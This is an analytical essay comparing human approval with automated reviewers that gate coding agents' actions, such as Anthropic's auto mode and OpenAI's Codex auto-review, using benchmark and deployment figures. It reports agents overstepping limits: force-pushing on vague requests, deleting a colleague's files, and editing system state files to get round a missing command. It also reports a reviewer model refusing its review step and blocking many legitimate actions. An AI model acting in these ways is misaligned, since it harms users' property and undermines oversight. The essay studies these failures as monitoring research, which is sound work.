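If ten actions in 10,000 are overeager, the filter alone would stop about nine of them and wrongly block about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about eight and wrongly block 40. Using the filter alone would therefore stop one more overeager action but wrongly block about 800 more harmless ones. That is too many for ordinary programming, where even a few wrong blocks an hour would drive users to switch the reviewer off. A company that makes a few large payments a day could reasonably skip the second stage and send everything the filter flags to a person.

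The 17% figure is imprecise because it rests on nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. It therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the model may miss more often. Anthropic has since moved the reviewer to a newer model. It missed 11% in the August experiment, but this doesn't establish an improvement because those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

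### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

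In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness on 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. Auto mode let through 81% of the overreach, partly because 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which skip review. When the usual command for a cleanup wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the overreach among the actions it did check. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, and these rates shouldn't be read as error rates for everyday use.

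In November, Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the overreach. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent deleted a colleague's. The benchmark counted this as overreach because the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files. In 132 of 143 cases, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

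The researchers then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent could change, and had the same reviewers judge the same actions again. The table compares the results with those from a repeat of the original test and adds *d′*, the measure of discrimination.

| Reviewer | Overreach approved: original request → limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request → limits stated | *d′*: original request → limits stated |
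|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | −0.2 → 3.5 |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | −0.1 → about 2.6 |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | −0.3 → 2.9 |

The reviewers did no better than chance with the original requests, but they judged well when one sentence was added to each. Those sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike a busy user's instructions. The Claude Code row is also based on only 24 cases of overreach.

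Using stronger models did not make up for the missing sentence. The larger OpenAI and Qwen models missed at least as much overreach as the standard ones. Claude Opus 5.5 missed one case instead of ten, but only because it refused to carry out the second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another test, up from 23.

Stating the limits also helped the agents. When they repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no overreach in 384 runs, so the reviewers had none to catch.

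### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Tests with planted or ambiguous actions can't show whether auto mode reduces harm in practice. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026 comes closer. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model scored severity from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The gap also appeared at every other level of severity.

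Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which end in serious harm. The safety systems flag all of the harmful sessions, plus 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions. The two modes are equally safe, but the harm rate among flagged sessions is 6.3% (63 in 1,000) for manual approval and 2.4% (63 in 2,625) for auto mode.

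Auto mode sessions might well attract more false alarms, because they run longer and because an attempt the reviewer blocked could still look alarming. That would make the published figures overstate auto mode's advantage, but they would understate it if the safety systems flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of sessions in each mode or the share flagged, which would be needed to settle this. The figures also don't measure the chance that an ordinary session ends in serious harm, which must be much lower if the safety systems flag only a small share of sessions.

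Outside firms have also attacked auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response to what they found.

### How OpenAI's reviewer differs

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, and an automated reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it. The paper illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and the agent had to stop and ask the user about three of those seven.

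OpenAI's reviewer can look up information itself, and it reads tool results and the agent's visible messages but not the agent's hidden reasoning. This makes it better able to find out whose job the agent wants to cancel, but also more exposed to planted instructions and persuasive explanations. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

The reviewer also weighs risk against permission. OpenAI says that in its own use, the reviewer can approve an action because the risk is low, or a riskier one because the user has clearly authorised it. But Yang and colleagues found that even when the request stated the limits, the reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

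### The case for replacing routine approval

The strongest reason to replace routine human approval is that people do it badly. Anthropic's testers also got worse as they went through more prompts, while the software's catch rate held steady.

Constant prompts also lead people to remove the safeguard. Trębacz and colleagues found users at OpenAI who had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one whose settings always let Codex start a second copy of itself with no restrictions. A reviewer that rarely interrupts gives people less reason to do this.

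Automated review can also cost less. Under the break-even rule, review by a clerk who catches 60% of wrong refunds was worthwhile only for refunds above about $300. Suppose an automated review costs two cents, catches 83% of wrong refunds, and blocks 0.4% of good ones at a cost of $5 each. Review would then be worthwhile for any refund above about $10. Those error rates come from programming, and a shop would have to measure its own, but it could clearly afford to have software check many actions that nobody would pay a person to read.

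### The case against

An agent and its reviewer can miss the same problem. This may be because they are similar models from the same company, but the better-documented cause is that both lack a fact only the user knows. In tests by Yang and colleagues, agents almost never proposed overreaching actions when the user named the target, but did so in 31% to 75% of tasks when requests were vaguest. Because neither knew the user's limit, the agent overreached and the reviewer didn't notice. A second reviewer with the same information would have added little.

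An advantage of human approval is that the user knows what she meant the agent to do. That knowledge helps only if the approval prompt shows her whose files the agent is about to delete and she reads it. Yang and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions, so nobody knows how many of these cases she would have caught.

Sometimes neither the request nor the command reveals the problem. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to deploy a project by running a program called *tool*. The program deploys the project but also overwrites part of the source code. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, and a person would probably have done the same. The researchers' alternative first runs the command in a sandbox and shows the reviewer what changed, which revealed the overwritten file. The whole approval took a median of 3.2 seconds,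 quick enough to collect this information routinely.

Trust can also shift from the agent to the reviewer. A programmer who used to wonder whether the agent's commands were safe may now assume that the reviewer allows only safe ones. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions, but answering such questions often leads users to state the limits that the reviewer needs.

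An automated reviewer makes accountability less clear inside the company, though probably not outside it. A customer whose data an agent deletes will still hold the deployer responsible, and a court is likely to treat the reviewer as one of the deployer's tools. But the log no longer contains the name of a person who approved the deletion. The programmer started the session, an administrator left the default in place, and the vendor wrote the rules while warning that they don't guarantee safety. Elish might see this as an improvement, since no clerk takes the blame for a click she had no time to consider. But nobody inside the company may feel responsible for checking whether the reviewer works.

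One remedy is to name an owner for the result. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) gives the team's principle as "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it into the shared code. This suits programming because merging is a deliberate final step. An agent that deletes a database overnight does so without such a step, so a company would have to decide beforehand who is responsible for the agent's permissions.

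### Whether a model can meet a duty of human oversight

Where the law requires human oversight, an automated reviewer can't provide it alone. The AI Act assigns oversight to people, and the British and Californian tests both depend on what a human reviewer does. Adding a second model, however accurate, makes the process more automated.

An automated reviewer can still help the people responsible for oversight, for instance by flagging unusual cases or stopping a system that malfunctions. Using it to choose which cases a person sees is riskier. If a British lender's reviewing model passes 20 of 300 credit recommendations to a clerk, the other 280 decisions have had no human involvement, and the lender owes those applicants the safeguards for automated decisions.

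Most actions of coding and office agents fall outside these duties, so a company is generally free to automate their review. If someone later accuses the company of negligence, an automated reviewer with measured error rates might even be better evidence of reasonable care than a log of hurried human approvals, although no court appears to have decided this.

Claude Code already keeps some approvals away from its automated reviewer. Anthropic's documentation explains that if a company requires a person to approve the use of a connected service, the request goes straight to the user. In organisations that use Claude Code's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise. These are product decisions, not legal opinions, but they let a company keep a person involved where it has to.

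### Who should review what

The results favour giving each kind of reviewer the decisions it handles best. Fixed limits, rather than a reviewer, should stop anything the agent must never do. Auto mode respects an instruction such as "don't push" typed into the conversation, but the reviewer can lose it when compaction shortens the conversation. Yue's agent may have lost her instruction to wait in the same way. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

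An automated reviewer suits the stream of commands that remain. People contribute more before the work starts, by stating what the agent may change and whose property is off limits. In Yang's tests, that information helped more than a stronger model did. Providing it takes a few seconds, while approving every command takes attention all day. Users also push back on plans much more often than on single commands, so plan review is a natural time to add limits missing from the request.

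A few actions still deserve a person's full attention just before they run. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it continued to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its testers had a low catch rate, but they had nothing at stake. An engineer who reviews two database migrations a week, and will have to repair the damage if one goes wrong, has more time and more reason to look carefully. Nobody has measured how much better she does, so the migration also needs a backup that the agent can't delete.

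Companies can adjust the amount of human review by watching results. Osmani and colleagues explain that the Claude Code team aims to spend as little time on human review as it can without increasing incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. A shop could do the same with refunds, where mistakes are frequent enough to measure. The method doesn't work for rare disasters. If unreviewed migrations would destroy a database once in five years, a company that stopped reviewing them would probably see a full year of good results first.
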